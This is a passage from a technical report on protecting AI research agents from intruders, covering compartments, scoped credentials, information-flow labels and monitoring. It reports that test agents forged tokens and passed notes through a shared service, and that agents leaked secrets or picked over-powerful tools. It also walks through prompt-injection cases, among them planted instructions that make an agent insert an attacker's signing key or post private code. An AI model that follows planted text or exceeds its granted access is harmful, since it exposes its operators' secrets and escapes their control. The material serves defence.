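The least certain part of the decision is how much restricting agents would disrupt work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to cause little disruption, level 3 to cause noticeable delays, and levels 4 and 5 to change how a company works. They give no figures for lost productivity. Of the 20 experts they consulted, only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group knew much more about preventing theft than about what slows research. The experts mostly agreed that strict measures were useful and expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the expense.

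Level 4 requires the most sensitive production workloads to run on networks with no internet connection. An agent there would lose some of its most useful abilities, since it could not look up a new paper or install a library until someone had brought in a copy. This would block most of the ways an outsider can plant text, though a poisoned file could still come in with the copies.

Level 5 would be far more burdensome. No one could work on protected insights from home, and staff might have to live on site and give up some travel. The buildings could take years to construct and get approved, and a developer might need the government's help with them and with vetting staff. Level 5 also allows no exceptions, even when systems are down. If teams' training jobs had been in separate compartments, Anthropic could not have let an agent search across them to fix tens of thousands of crashes under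 that rule. The search took about two hours, and Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days.

The cost of compartments depends heavily on how much they slow research. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, according to an estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. For a rough calculation, suppose a developer improves at that rate and spends $1 billion a year on computing. If compartments slow its algorithmic research by a fifth, then after a year it needs 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as much computing power as it would without them to get the same result, which costs roughly $230 million extra. A 5 percent slowdown would cost about $53 million.

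Suppose also that a theft of its insights would cost the developer $500 million, and that compartments reduce the yearly chance of one from 30 percent to 10 percent. The expected saving is then $100 million a year, which is clearly enough to justify a 5 percent slowdown and clearly too little to justify a 20 percent one. All these numbers are invented except the eight-month rate, which describes the whole field and may not fit one company.

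The calculation also counts only the developer's own losses. A theft by a hostile state could harm many other people, so a government might want stricter compartments than the developer would choose. Stolen insights may also be growing more valuable to thieves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. But Clymer and colleagues warn that a thief who also steals capable AI software could use it to build stronger systems without a large team of skilled researchers.

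A developer can measure how much compartments slow work down. It should be able to count from its logs how many finished tasks involved files from more than one compartment. If only 3 percent did, a boundary would probably not affect the other 97 percent. The developer could then take a few hundred past tasks and give each to two agents, one with access to the whole code base and one with access to a single compartment. Comparing how often the agents succeed and how much human help they need would give a better estimate than asking researchers, who have good reason to dislike the restrictions. The test would still miss the occasions when an agent with wide access finds something useful that nobody had asked for.

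## Scoping agents' identities, credentials and tasks

Once a developer has decided which compartment an agent may enter, it has to decide what the agent may do there and under whose identity. A compartment may hold forty people's code and results, but a typical task needs very little of that material. If the agent has rights to everything in the compartment, an intruder who takes over the agent gets those rights too.

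### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can log in as the researcher who started it, share a service account (an account for a program instead of a person) with many other agents, or have its own identity and act for the researcher through delegated access.

| Identity | What an intruder in one session can use | What the logs record | What stops working if the developer cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
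| The researcher's own account | Everything she can open | Her name, whether she or her agent acted | Her own work and all her agents |
| A common service account | Everything that any agent on the account may need | The account's name, but not who asked | Every agent that uses the account |
| The agent's own identity, with delegated access | Whatever the agent may do for her | Both names | That agent |

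Running an agent under the researcher's own account is the simplest choice, and it can't give the agent more rights than she has, but it can let other people use her rights. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The most common problem was that nobody controlled who could use an agent. Several agents held individual users' credentials and answered any authorised user on the internal network. The testers could often copy the credentials and use them elsewhere. NVIDIA does not say how many agents it tested or how many had each problem.

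In its advice on least privilege for agents, Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named human owner and a written purpose. It warns that when agents share a secret, nobody can tell which of them acted, and cancelling the secret is slow and incomplete. Microsoft sells identity software, but its advice fits what happened at OpenAI, where many test runs shared one credential for the package service.

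Microsoft suggests keeping an agent's separate identity stable across tasks and making its rights temporary. For example, an agent that fixes training scripts could keep the same identity for a year and get different rights each time a researcher uses it.

### The overlap of three sets of rights

An agent should be able to take an action only if the researcher using it is allowed to take that action, the agent's role permits it, and the task requires it.

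The researcher who wanted to test a new learning-rate schedule asks her agent to add it to the training script, copy a setting from the data team's repository, and get the change into the main code. The access rights below are invented.

| Action | Researcher may | Role may | Task requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the training repository | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Write to a new branch of it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
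| Merge the branch into the main code | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Read the evaluation repository | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Read the data team's repository | No | Yes | Yes | Blocked |

The role's limit prevents the agent from merging, so a person has to do it. The user's limit prevents the researcher from using the agent to get the data team's files, which it can read for other people. The task's limit reduces what an intruder gains the most. Even if the researcher and the role can both read 40 repositories, an intruder who takes over this session can read only one of them.

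The developer must derive the task's rights from the researcher's request, before the agent reads anything from outside. Otherwise an intruder could plant a sentence in a bug report saying that the task also requires the evaluation repository. The researcher's rights can also change while the agent works. If she leaves the team at noon, an overlap calculated at nine would still include her old access, so the developer should recalculate the overlap each time it renews the agent's access.

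Checking the overlap one action at a time can miss actions that are harmful only together. An agent may have good reasons to read unreleased code and to post on a public issue tracker, but few tasks need both. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a similar system that combines an upper limit for each role with the context of the task, and adds a list of forbidden combinations.

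### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The overlap rule applies the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it as control AC-6 in SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls.

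*Permission Denied* (2026) applies that control and several related ones to coding agents. It describes a test that restricts an agent's network access, file access and system privileges step by step and measures how the agent's success and costs change. The operating system enforces the restrictions on every program the agent starts, so the agent can't avoid them by launching another program.

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* explains why extra privileges are dangerous even in a program that nobody has broken into. A compiler (a program that turns source code into software) had permission to write usage statistics in a system directory that also held the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the name of the billing file as the destination. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote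 the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own authority to do something the user had no authority to do.

An agent is in the same position if it has standing rights, meaning rights it holds whether or not its current task needs them. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes how this happens in coding agents. The harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls, has the user's privileges, while the model chooses which files and commands to use them on. If an intruder's text gets the model to name a secret file, the harness opens it with those privileges. The code host receives a valid request from an account with permission and cannot detect that an outsider prompted it.

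The compiler could have checked which file name came from the user. This check is much harder for a model, because it receives the researcher's request and the intruder's text in one stream. Removing the agent's standing rights is safer, because an intruder who misleads the agent then has fewer rights to misuse.

Common software for building agents leaves much of this work to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examines LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three control which tools an agent has, but by default they don't check whether each call is permitted with the values the model chose. An agent with a tool for writing files could therefore write to any file the tool can reach.

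*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a developer has to apply least privilege. For the learning-rate task, they could work like this:

- Tools: the agent gets the code-host tool but no tool for sending email.
- Calls: it can use the tool only at steps that need it.
- Arguments: it can name the training repository but no other.
- Data: it receives the training script without any passwords stored in it.
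- Delegation: a sub-agent that runs the tests gets no right to edit the script.

### A task from request to revocation

A developer can enforce these limits with a token that states what the agent may do and when the permission ends.

1. The researcher starts the task, and the orchestrator asks an authorisation service for the rights it needs.
2. The service works out the overlap and records what it has granted.
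3. It issues a token that names the agent, the researcher, the repository, the permitted actions and an expiry time 15 minutes away. It signs the token with a private key, so that other systems can detect a forgery.
4. The agent makes its calls, and the code host checks the token's signature, expiry time and permissions on each one.
5. After 15 minutes the token stops working. If the task is still running, the orchestrator asks for another.
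6. When the task ends, or when security staff stop it, the service revokes the grant and issues no more tokens.

An agent that works for eight hours overnight would use 32 of these 15-minute tokens. A thief who copies one at a random moment has an average of seven and a half minutes to use it, whereas a key that lasts 90 days would give him an average of 45 days. In the two thefts that Wiz traced, heavy use of the stolen keys began days after the first test, when a 15-minute token would already have expired. But short expiry does little against an intruder who stays in the session, since he can use each new token as it arrives.

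If the code host checks only a token's signature and expiry time, it will accept the token until it expires, even if the authorisation service has already revoked the grant. To stop the agent at once, the host has to check with the service that each token is still valid, or keep an up-to-date list of cancelled ones. This adds a little delay to every call, and work may stop if the service fails. A developer could accept a 15-minute delay in revocation for ordinary code and require an immediate check for a compartment's most valuable files.

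Microsoft recommends that each system check the agent's rights itself. Otherwise, an intruder who gets past the orchestrator can use any system that trusts the orchestrator. Microsoft also advises developers to practise disabling an agent and replacing its credentials, as they would test any other feature. Temporary access tends to become permanent if it has no expiry date.

*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each action correctly and keeping privileges minimal throughout a task. An agent might work for three hours and need to write to the repository only in the last minute. Even if every call it makes is legitimate, granting write permission at the start leaves an intruder 179 extra minutes to misuse it. The service could instead give the agent write access when it is ready to submit its change, and withdraw that access afterwards.

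### A token in the sandbox or a broker outside it

The developer also has to decide where to keep the token. If the token is in the sandbox, the agent can use ordinary tools unchanged. Alternatively, the orchestrator or another service outside the sandbox can act as a credential broker, which holds the real credential and makes each call for the agent.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a broker of this kind. The agent gets a token that identifies its session but does not work on the services it needs to use. It sends this token to the broker with each call. The broker looks up what the user has approved, and if that covers the call, the broker adds the user's real credential and forwards the request.

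An agent can't reveal a credential that only the broker has. Developers often put secrets in environment variables instead, which any program in the sandbox can read. This is reasonable when only the developer's own code runs there, but an agent may run code written by strangers. In NVIDIA's tests, even where network controls stopped the testers from sending credentials out directly, they could often get the agent to reveal them in its chat replies.

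| What the intruder takes over | With a token in the sandbox | With a broker outside it |
|---|---|---|
| One session | Every call the token permits, and the token itself | The calls the broker allows, while the session lasts |
| One identity, through a copied token | Every call the token permits, from his own machine, until it expires | Calls through the broker only, or none if it accepts that token only from the original sandbox |
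| The agent platform | The tokens in every sandbox he controls, and any he can have issued | Every credential in the broker, for all the sessions it serves |
| The key that signs tokens | New tokens for any agent or person, with any rights the key can grant | The same |

Running a separate broker for each compartment limits what an intruder gets by taking over one broker. Each broker can also request a short-lived token when it needs one instead of storing a permanent key. NVIDIA recommends that developers keep such tokens narrow and revoke them as soon as the task is complete.

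Short expiry times don't stop an intruder who has stolen the signing key, because he can make his own tokens, as OpenAI's test agents did in July 2026. The code host reads the name, permissions and expiry time from the token itself, so the intruder can set them to whatever he likes. If the developer shortens the limit from an hour to five minutes, the intruder makes a new token every five minutes. Replacing the key shuts him out but also cancels every legitimate agent's token.

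Developers can keep a signing key in a hardware device that signs tokens but never releases the key. An intruder who controls the authorisation service could still use the device to sign tokens, but only until the developer removed him, and the device could log each signature. Using a separate key for each compartment limits what any one key can open.

An intruder might also get a developer to adopt the intruder's own signing key. In an invented example from Bouras and colleagues, a sabotaged test prints an official-looking message that a signing key has changed and that the agent should put the new one, which belongs to the attacker, in the source code. If the agent makes the change and someone merges it, the attacker can forge login tokens without having stolen anything. A rule against reading password files would not stop the agent, because the key goes in an ordinary source file.

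### Systems that set permissions for each task

Writing a separate list of permissions for every task is too much work for researchers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can choose its permissions once. An agent gets a new job in plain English each time and may discover partway through that it needs other permissions. Several research groups have built systems that write the permissions automatically. Three of these systems are described below, and two of them have published tests against attacks.

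*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. A rule might let the agent send Slack messages, but only to Alice. A separate program checks each call against the rules and blocks anything they don't permit.

In Progent, the model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. A logic solver checks whether the new rules allow only calls that the old ones already allowed. If so, Progent applies the change automatically. Any other change needs a person's approval, so planted text alone can't widen the agent's permissions.

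*Authority Is Not a String* describes CapScope, a system for coding agents. Before the agent reads any file contents, a model uses the user's request and the names of the project's files to predict which files and commands the task will need. CapScope then limits the agent to those files and commands for the whole task. Each sub-agent gets access to only some of them, so the one that reads test results may be able to run tests but not edit code.

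MiniScope instead calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's plan. It uses the permission groups that services such as Gmail already publish, and prompts the user to approve any that the agent doesn't have yet.

| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo: banking, Slack, travel and office tasks | 39.9% without it, 1.0% with it | Similar with and without it |
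| Progent | ASB: ten types of agent | 70.3% without it, 3.9% with it | Similar with and without it |
| CapScope | 300 attempts to repair Python code, with planted instructions | 44–63% under three other designs, 4% with it | 91%, against 91–96% under the other designs |
| MiniScope | Generated requests for ten real applications | Not measured | Not measured, but it added 1–6% to running time |

The Progent results are encouraging. In the main tests, the system accepted every request for wider rights, to simulate a careless user, so the improvement came mainly from the rules the model wrote rather than from Progent's guarantee. The first set of rules alone, with no updates, cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the first rules and each request for wider rights, attack success fell to zero. Only 6 percent of the updates needed such a review.

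Most of these tests used GPT-4o, now an old model. Newer models resist planted text better, so Progent's benefit could be smaller with them. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8 percent of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5 percent with it.

A research agent is also harder to restrict than an office assistant. A rule can limit who receives a Slack message, but much of a research agent's work goes through a command line, where a permitted command can do almost anything. CapScope can let an agent run the project's tests and nothing else, but running the tests also runs whatever code is in the project, including any an intruder has added, so Bouras and colleagues say the agent still needs a sandbox. They also say that CapScope does not keep data secret, because an agent can read something under one permission and write it elsewhere under another.

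CapScope's test was small, with five repair tasks and 75 runs for each design. CapScope completed 68 repairs, and the other designs completed between 68 and 72. That difference could easily be chance, so a developer would need a much larger test to find out how often the limits block necessary work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring these false denials, along with delays and the burden on users, because a system could stop every attack by blocking everything.

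MiniScope calculates an agent's permissions, which avoids the errors that language models make when they choose them. Zhu and colleagues gave models the agent's plan and asked them for the smallest sufficient permissions. The commercial models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the calculated answer 70 to 83 percent of the time, and the open models 20 to 34 percent. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites another study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted sensitive ones that it didn't. Making a model more cautious would fix only the second error.

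But if planted text has added "delete this email" to the plan, MiniScope correctly works out the smallest set of permissions that includes deletion, and the user has to notice that something is wrong. There may also be more than one smallest set, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. For example, an agent might be able to get a test result by reading the build system's logs or by running the test itself. Neither permission includes the other, so the developer has to decide which one an intruder could do more harm with.

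### How narrow permissions become wide again

Over-broad defaults are common even in widely used products. Zhu and colleagues examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found six that requested more access than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector only offered functions for reading messages, but its permissions also let it change and delete them. Those permissions covered 50 operations, although the connector needed only 32.

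Default permissions can also widen gradually. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent permission to read, then wants it to fix the problems it finds. The team grants a broad right to make changes because that is quicker than designing a new role, and nobody narrows it later. Agents may then use the extra access even when they don't need it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30 percent of the time.

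Attackers can encourage this through the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks the permissions these files request. The tool removes one permission, reruns the task, and flags the permission as unnecessary if the result still passes its tests. A developer could use the same method on its agents' roles, though it might wrongly remove a permission that agents need only once a month.

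Requiring a person to approve each action is less safe than it seems, because people soon stop reading the requests. By Ghaffary's figures, Anthropic analysed about 370 agent decisions a second in August 2026. If one in a thousand needed approval, staff would get about 32,000 requests a day, and reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 33 people working full time.

Users often avoid permission prompts by choosing "always allow". *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives the example of a user who lets a search tool run without asking while she works on a sales project. The tool can search her whole home directory, and it keeps that permission after her reason for granting it no longer applies.

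MiniScope reduces confirmation prompts by grouping similar operations. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, it still required confirmation for 18 to 60 percent of them, depending on the user's habits. Another approach is to let a model approve routine actions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for a classifier that does this. The classifier missed about nine of 52 actions (17 percent) that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic chose those cases for the test, so the figure doesn't measure how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

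Careful limits on permissions can fail if sub-agents inherit everything the main agent is allowed to do. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software for coding agents that gives each sub-agent a separate history and task list, but uses one setting to control file editing for the whole session. If a researcher turns it on so that the main agent can fix a bug, a sub-agent that reads strangers' bug reports may also be able to edit files, unless another permission check stops it. Sub-agents that read outside text are the most likely to encounter planted instructions, so they should have the fewest permissions.

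Even an agent with permission to read only one file can leak every secret in that file. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that an engineer asked a coding assistant to review software changes. The project's instructions were to get a GitLab access token from a settings file, which also held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and each time sent the contents to an outside AI service.

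The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor whose monitoring product observed the sessions, and TechRadar does not report any independent confirmation. It also does not report that an outsider got the passwords, but an intruder who took over any of those ten sessions could have, and so could anyone who later broke into a store of the transcripts. To protect the GitLab token, the developer would have had to move it into a broker or at least a separate file, because a rule that let the assistant read only that file would still have exposed it.

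Even when the assistant worked on a fresh copy of the project without the file, it exposed more passwords by printing all the computer's environment variables.

NordLayer also describes an employee whose AI assistant could not read the company's internal documentation through its official connection. The employee asked whether a new API token would work instead, and it did. A developer can block tokens that employees create for themselves, but it has to respond quickly when they need more access, or they will paste the documents into the chat.

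## Tracking what an agent has read and restricting where it can send it

An agent that is allowed to read files in one compartment and write to another can leak a secret by copying it from the first to the second, even though each request it makes is permitted.

Agents already leak internal data by accident. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* reports that agents at more than 300 organisations, including an unnamed frontier AI lab, published internal images where anyone could download them. Developers had asked the agents to prove that a change to a user interface worked. GitHub accepts images in pull requests only through a browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some put the screenshots in public repositories. At one manufacturer, the screenshots included customers' billing records. In 93 percent of cases,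 the repositories were under employees' own usernames, outside the company's GitHub account.

Each agent had good reason to look at the screen it was fixing and to use GitHub. An intruder who takes over such an agent can use the same two permissions on purpose.

### A label that grows with each read

A developer can close this gap by making what an agent may write depend on what it has already read. Every file gets a label that lists the compartments its content came from. Every agent session also has a label, which starts out empty. When the session reads a file, the orchestrator adds the file's label to the session's:

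session label after reading = session label before ∪ file's label

The session may write to a destination only if that destination is allowed to hold material from every compartment in the session's label. Whatever the session writes gets the session's whole label, so the next agent to read it inherits the same restrictions.

Suppose an agent may read ALPINE and SUMMIT, the training and data compartments in the RAND example, and may write to a third compartment, CREST, which runs evaluations.

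| Step | What the agent does | Session label afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a training script in ALPINE | ALPINE | Allowed |
| 2 | Saves a note in ALPINE | ALPINE | Allowed |
| 3 | Reads a table of data mixes in SUMMIT | ALPINE, SUMMIT | Allowed |
| 4 | Tries to save another note in ALPINE | ALPINE, SUMMIT | Blocked, because ALPINE may not hold SUMMIT's material |
| 5 | Tries to write a summary to CREST | ALPINE, SUMMIT | Blocked, because CREST may hold neither |
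| 6 | Writes the summary to a folder for people with access to both | ALPINE, SUMMIT | Allowed, and the summary gets both labels |

The rule blocks step 5 even if the summary contains nothing secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the developer has to assume every part of a model's input affected its answer, because nobody can yet reliably work out which parts did.

Labels also have to cover data in shared services. OpenAI's test agents left notes for each other on the package service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this as a failure of both isolation and information flow control. If the service had stored each note with the label of the run that wrote it, other runs could have been barred from reading it.

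The labels and the software that updates them must be somewhere the agent can't change them. If they are in the orchestrator, an intruder who controls the orchestrator can erase them. The code host can limit the damage by keeping its own record of which session read which files and checking that record before it accepts a write.

### Three older rules about secrets

The restriction on writing comes from military computing. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a model for the US Air Force in which every document has a level, such as secret or top secret, and a set of categories that work much like compartments. Users can't read documents above their clearance, and a program that is reading a secret document can't write to a less secret one. Bell and LaPadula trusted cleared officers not to copy secrets into the wrong file, but an officer might unknowingly run a program containing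 hidden code that copied them. An agent that follows instructions planted in the text it reads could leak secrets in the same way.

Dorothy Denning showed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that the same approach works for many other kinds of label. The labels need an order, from less to more restrictive, and a rule for combining any two into the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both. For example, a label can list the people who may read a file. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

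*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (David Brewer and Michael Nash, 1989) limits what a financial consultant may read based on what she has already read. A new consultant may open the files of any bank. Once she has read one bank's confidential files, she can't open those of a competing bank, though she can still work for an oil company. Bell and LaPadula's restriction on writing would let her read both banks' files and limit only where she could put the results.

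### Limiting how much one intruder can collect

An AI developer could use Brewer and Nash's rule to prevent any one agent session from reading all of its best training recipe. Suppose the recipe is split into eight parts, each in its own compartment, and a session may read any two. Once a session has opened two compartments, the access system refuses it the other six, so an intruder who takes over that session gets at most two of the eight parts.

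An intruder with four sessions can read a different pair of parts in each and collect all eight. The developer can prevent this by applying the limit to each person, counting what has been read across all their agents. The intruder can then get only two parts from one person's agents, however many sessions he takes over, and needs the agents of at least three more people to get the rest.

The count should also continue after a session ends, because an intruder may have kept a copy of what the agent read. If the limit resets each morning, the intruder can collect the whole recipe in four days from one researcher's agents. With a limit that never resets, though, researchers who change projects will need someone to approve an exception.

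Per-person limits do little against an intruder in the orchestrator, because he can use everyone's sessions. Limiting the whole platform to two compartments would stop him, but it would also stop the other six teams from using the platform, so a developer that wants this protection needs separate platforms.

### CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent reads anything

Labels can also keep an outsider's text from controlling an agent's actions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this by choosing the actions before reading that text. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to summarize the newest public bug report on the data loader and post the summary to her team's channel.

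1. A planning model reads her request, but not the bug report, and writes a short program: fetch the report, summarise it, post the summary to the channel.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. To summarise the report, the interpreter calls a second model that has no tools. It stores the answer in a variable, a named container whose contents the planning model does not read.
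4. The interpreter keeps track of which sources each variable came from. Before each tool call, it checks those sources against the developer's policy.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what influences agents, describes this as separating control flow (the choice of actions) from data flow. Text hidden in the bug report can make the summary wrong, but it can't add to the program a line that reads the training code.

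Text from an outside source might still change the details of an action. If the researcher asks the agent to email the summary to whoever is listed in the report as the maintainer, an intruder can put his own address there. The program then runs as intended and sends him the summary. The policy has to prevent this by blocking email to any address that came from an outside source.

A fixed plan works well when the researcher can predict the steps. It is a poor fit for debugging, because an agent has to read the error message before it can tell which file to open.

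### FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one action at a time and can change course after each result. Every piece of data has a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it, and an integrity label, which records whether it came from a trusted source.

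When a tool returns something from a less trusted source than the session has used so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model then has three options:

- It can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
- It can have an isolated model, with no tools, answer a question about the contents.
- It can open the variable, which adds the label to the session and may rule out later actions.

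Before each tool call, a separate program checks the labels. Under the strictest policy, an action with consequences, such as a bank transfer, can go ahead only if nothing untrusted has influenced it. The program also blocks any message if one or more of its recipients aren't permitted to read its contents.

FIDES can relax these rules when the isolated model's answer is very short. Suppose an agent needs to know whether a public bug report concerns the data loader. If the isolated model may answer only yes or no, whoever wrote the report can influence only one bit of what the planning model reads, which is too little to carry a planted instruction. An intruder can still affect which option the agent takes, so each option has to be safe. Repeated answers can convey more information, as they do in a reviewed channel, so they need a limit too.

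#### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which was also used to test Progent and has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals across four settings. They paired each task with every attack goal in the same setting and ran everything five times. The task figures below are simple averages of the four settings without attacks.

| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
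|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with its checks turned off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack in both designs, but they halved the ordinary agent's success rate. Costa and colleagues call FIDES's loss of usefulness "modest", which seems too mild a word for a fall from 84 to 50 percent. Much of the loss seems to come from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with label checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably lose less.

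A better model can't recover all of the loss, because the policy is meant to block some of the tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. Research agents routinely do this when they follow the set-up instructions in a public repository.

The result of zero successful attacks also depends on correct labels. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real developer doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face. If it wrongly marks a source as trusted, an intruder can plant text there and the checks will let it through.

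FIDES also treats the user's own messages as trustworthy, so any instruction a thief gives an agent while logged in as a researcher counts as the researcher's own. The limits on who may receive each file help only if the developer enforces them even when the instruction is trusted.

A patient intruder may also be able to get secrets out indirectly. Suppose an agent opens one public web page if a secret setting is on and another if it is off. The agent has sent no secret data, but anyone who can see which page it opened learns the setting. FIDES does not prevent such leaks, because a rule strict enough to stop them would block nearly all outside communication once the agent had read anything secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which sets out a formal theory of information flow in agents, argues that this gap matters most in systems where data can easily become instructions, as it can in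 language models, because an attacker can then leak information this way efficiently.

#### Labels in a coding agent

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental version of FIDES for GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. This version labels everything from public repositories as public and untrusted, and everything from private repositories as private and trusted. The agent has a single label, which it updates after every tool result.

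The post uses the example of an attack that researchers demonstrated in 2025. A stranger opens an issue in a company's public repository, asking for information from a private one. An employee's agent reads the issue, opens the private repository and posts the answer in public. Labels would mark the agent's session as both untrusted and private by the time it tries to post the answer, so the policy would stop it. An agent that works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, can continue uninterrupted.

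This shows how labels could work in a coding agent, but Microsoft doesn't report how many attacks they stopped or how many tasks they kept the agent from completing. The experimental version also covers only some of GitHub's tools. An agent that can run arbitrary commands has many other ways to send data, so the developer would have to label those as well.

Treating private repositories as trusted is convenient but risky for an AI developer. An intruder with one employee's password can plant instructions in a private repository, and every agent that reads them will trust them. It would be safer to record the compartment and account each file came from, and to trust a file only for tasks in that compartment.

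### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A developer that isn't ready to label everything can use a simpler test and check whether an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An intruder can plant instructions in the content that make the agent fetch the private data and send it out over the external connection. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this attack.

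Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from later that year, turns a similar list into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent or some other reliable check should approve its actions.

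Many research tasks need all three. Suppose an agent has to test a published training method in the company's private code. It reads the public repository, edits the private training script and downloads a library from the internet. A developer could split the task:

| Session | Outside material | Private code | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the public repository, downloads the library and writes a description of the method | Yes | No | Yes |
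| Applies the method to the private script | Yes, through the description and library | Yes | No |

Neither session has the lethal trifecta. An intruder can plant instructions in the description, but the session that reads it can't send him the private code. He could still get that session to add a hidden flaw to the training script. Willison's test doesn't cover this attack, because the flaw stays inside the company. Meta's rule does cover it, because editing the script counts as changing something, so a person would have to review the edit before the script runs.

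The split also slows the work. If the test fails because the description left something out, the second session can't look it up and has to ask for another round. An agent that needs ten rounds may take much longer than one with free access, so researchers will be tempted to combine the sessions.

Both rules are meant for an intruder who gets in through text the agent reads. An intruder who has stolen a token or controls the sandbox can direct a session that has never read anything from outside. A designer who assumes breach should therefore treat every session as though it had already read hostile text. Under Willison's test, a session can then have access to private data or the ability to communicate externally, but not both.

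Neither rule prevents leaks between compartments. An agent with no internet access could still copy ALPINE's recipe into SUMMIT, where an intruder with only SUMMIT's credentials could read it. Preventing this requires labels that record which compartment data came from, not just whether it is private.

### Watching what crosses between compartments

A developer that can't block every improper transfer can at least try to detect them. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require central records of every read, write and export that crosses a compartment boundary. Someone who repeatedly copies from several compartments into one destination should trigger an alert.

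At level 4, the operating system's tags also cover exports and temporary files. Writing either to an unauthorised location, such as a removable drive, requires a logged exemption. The operating system can't track text that an agent sends to a model on another machine, so the orchestrator has to transfer the tag with it.

#### Marked copies and decoys

Level 4 includes a unique mark in each copy of a critical file and a canary trap. In a canary trap, the developer gives people slightly different versions of a training recipe or its settings and watches for any of those versions to appear outside the company.

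Agents make both kinds of marker less reliable. Summarizing usually removes a marker that depends on wording or layout. An altered number is more likely to survive, but a legitimate agent may use it in an experiment, so the developer can alter only values that make little difference. An intruder with two sessions can also compare their copies and find the altered values. Even a perfect marker identifies the leak only after the recipe surfaces, and a competitor that uses the recipe privately may never reveal it.

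Companies also plant decoy documents that no employee has any reason to open, and treat anyone who opens one as suspicious. This works badly with agents that search widely. Suppose a developer has a million files and runs 30,000 sessions a day, each of which opens 200 files at random. Agents will open each decoy by accident about six times a day, so 50 decoys will produce about 300 false alarms a day. A better alarm would use a distinctive phrase in each decoy and go off only when that phrase turns up in another compartment or in an outgoing message. An intruder could still avoid this alarm by having the agent paraphrase the decoy.

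#### False alarms among thousands of agents

Monitoring ordinary files has the same difficulty. Suppose a developer runs 200,000 sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, raising 1,400 false alarms a week. If an intruder takes over one session a week and the monitor always catches it, 1,400 of every 1,401 alarms are still false. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, staff would spend about 350 hours a week to find one intruder.

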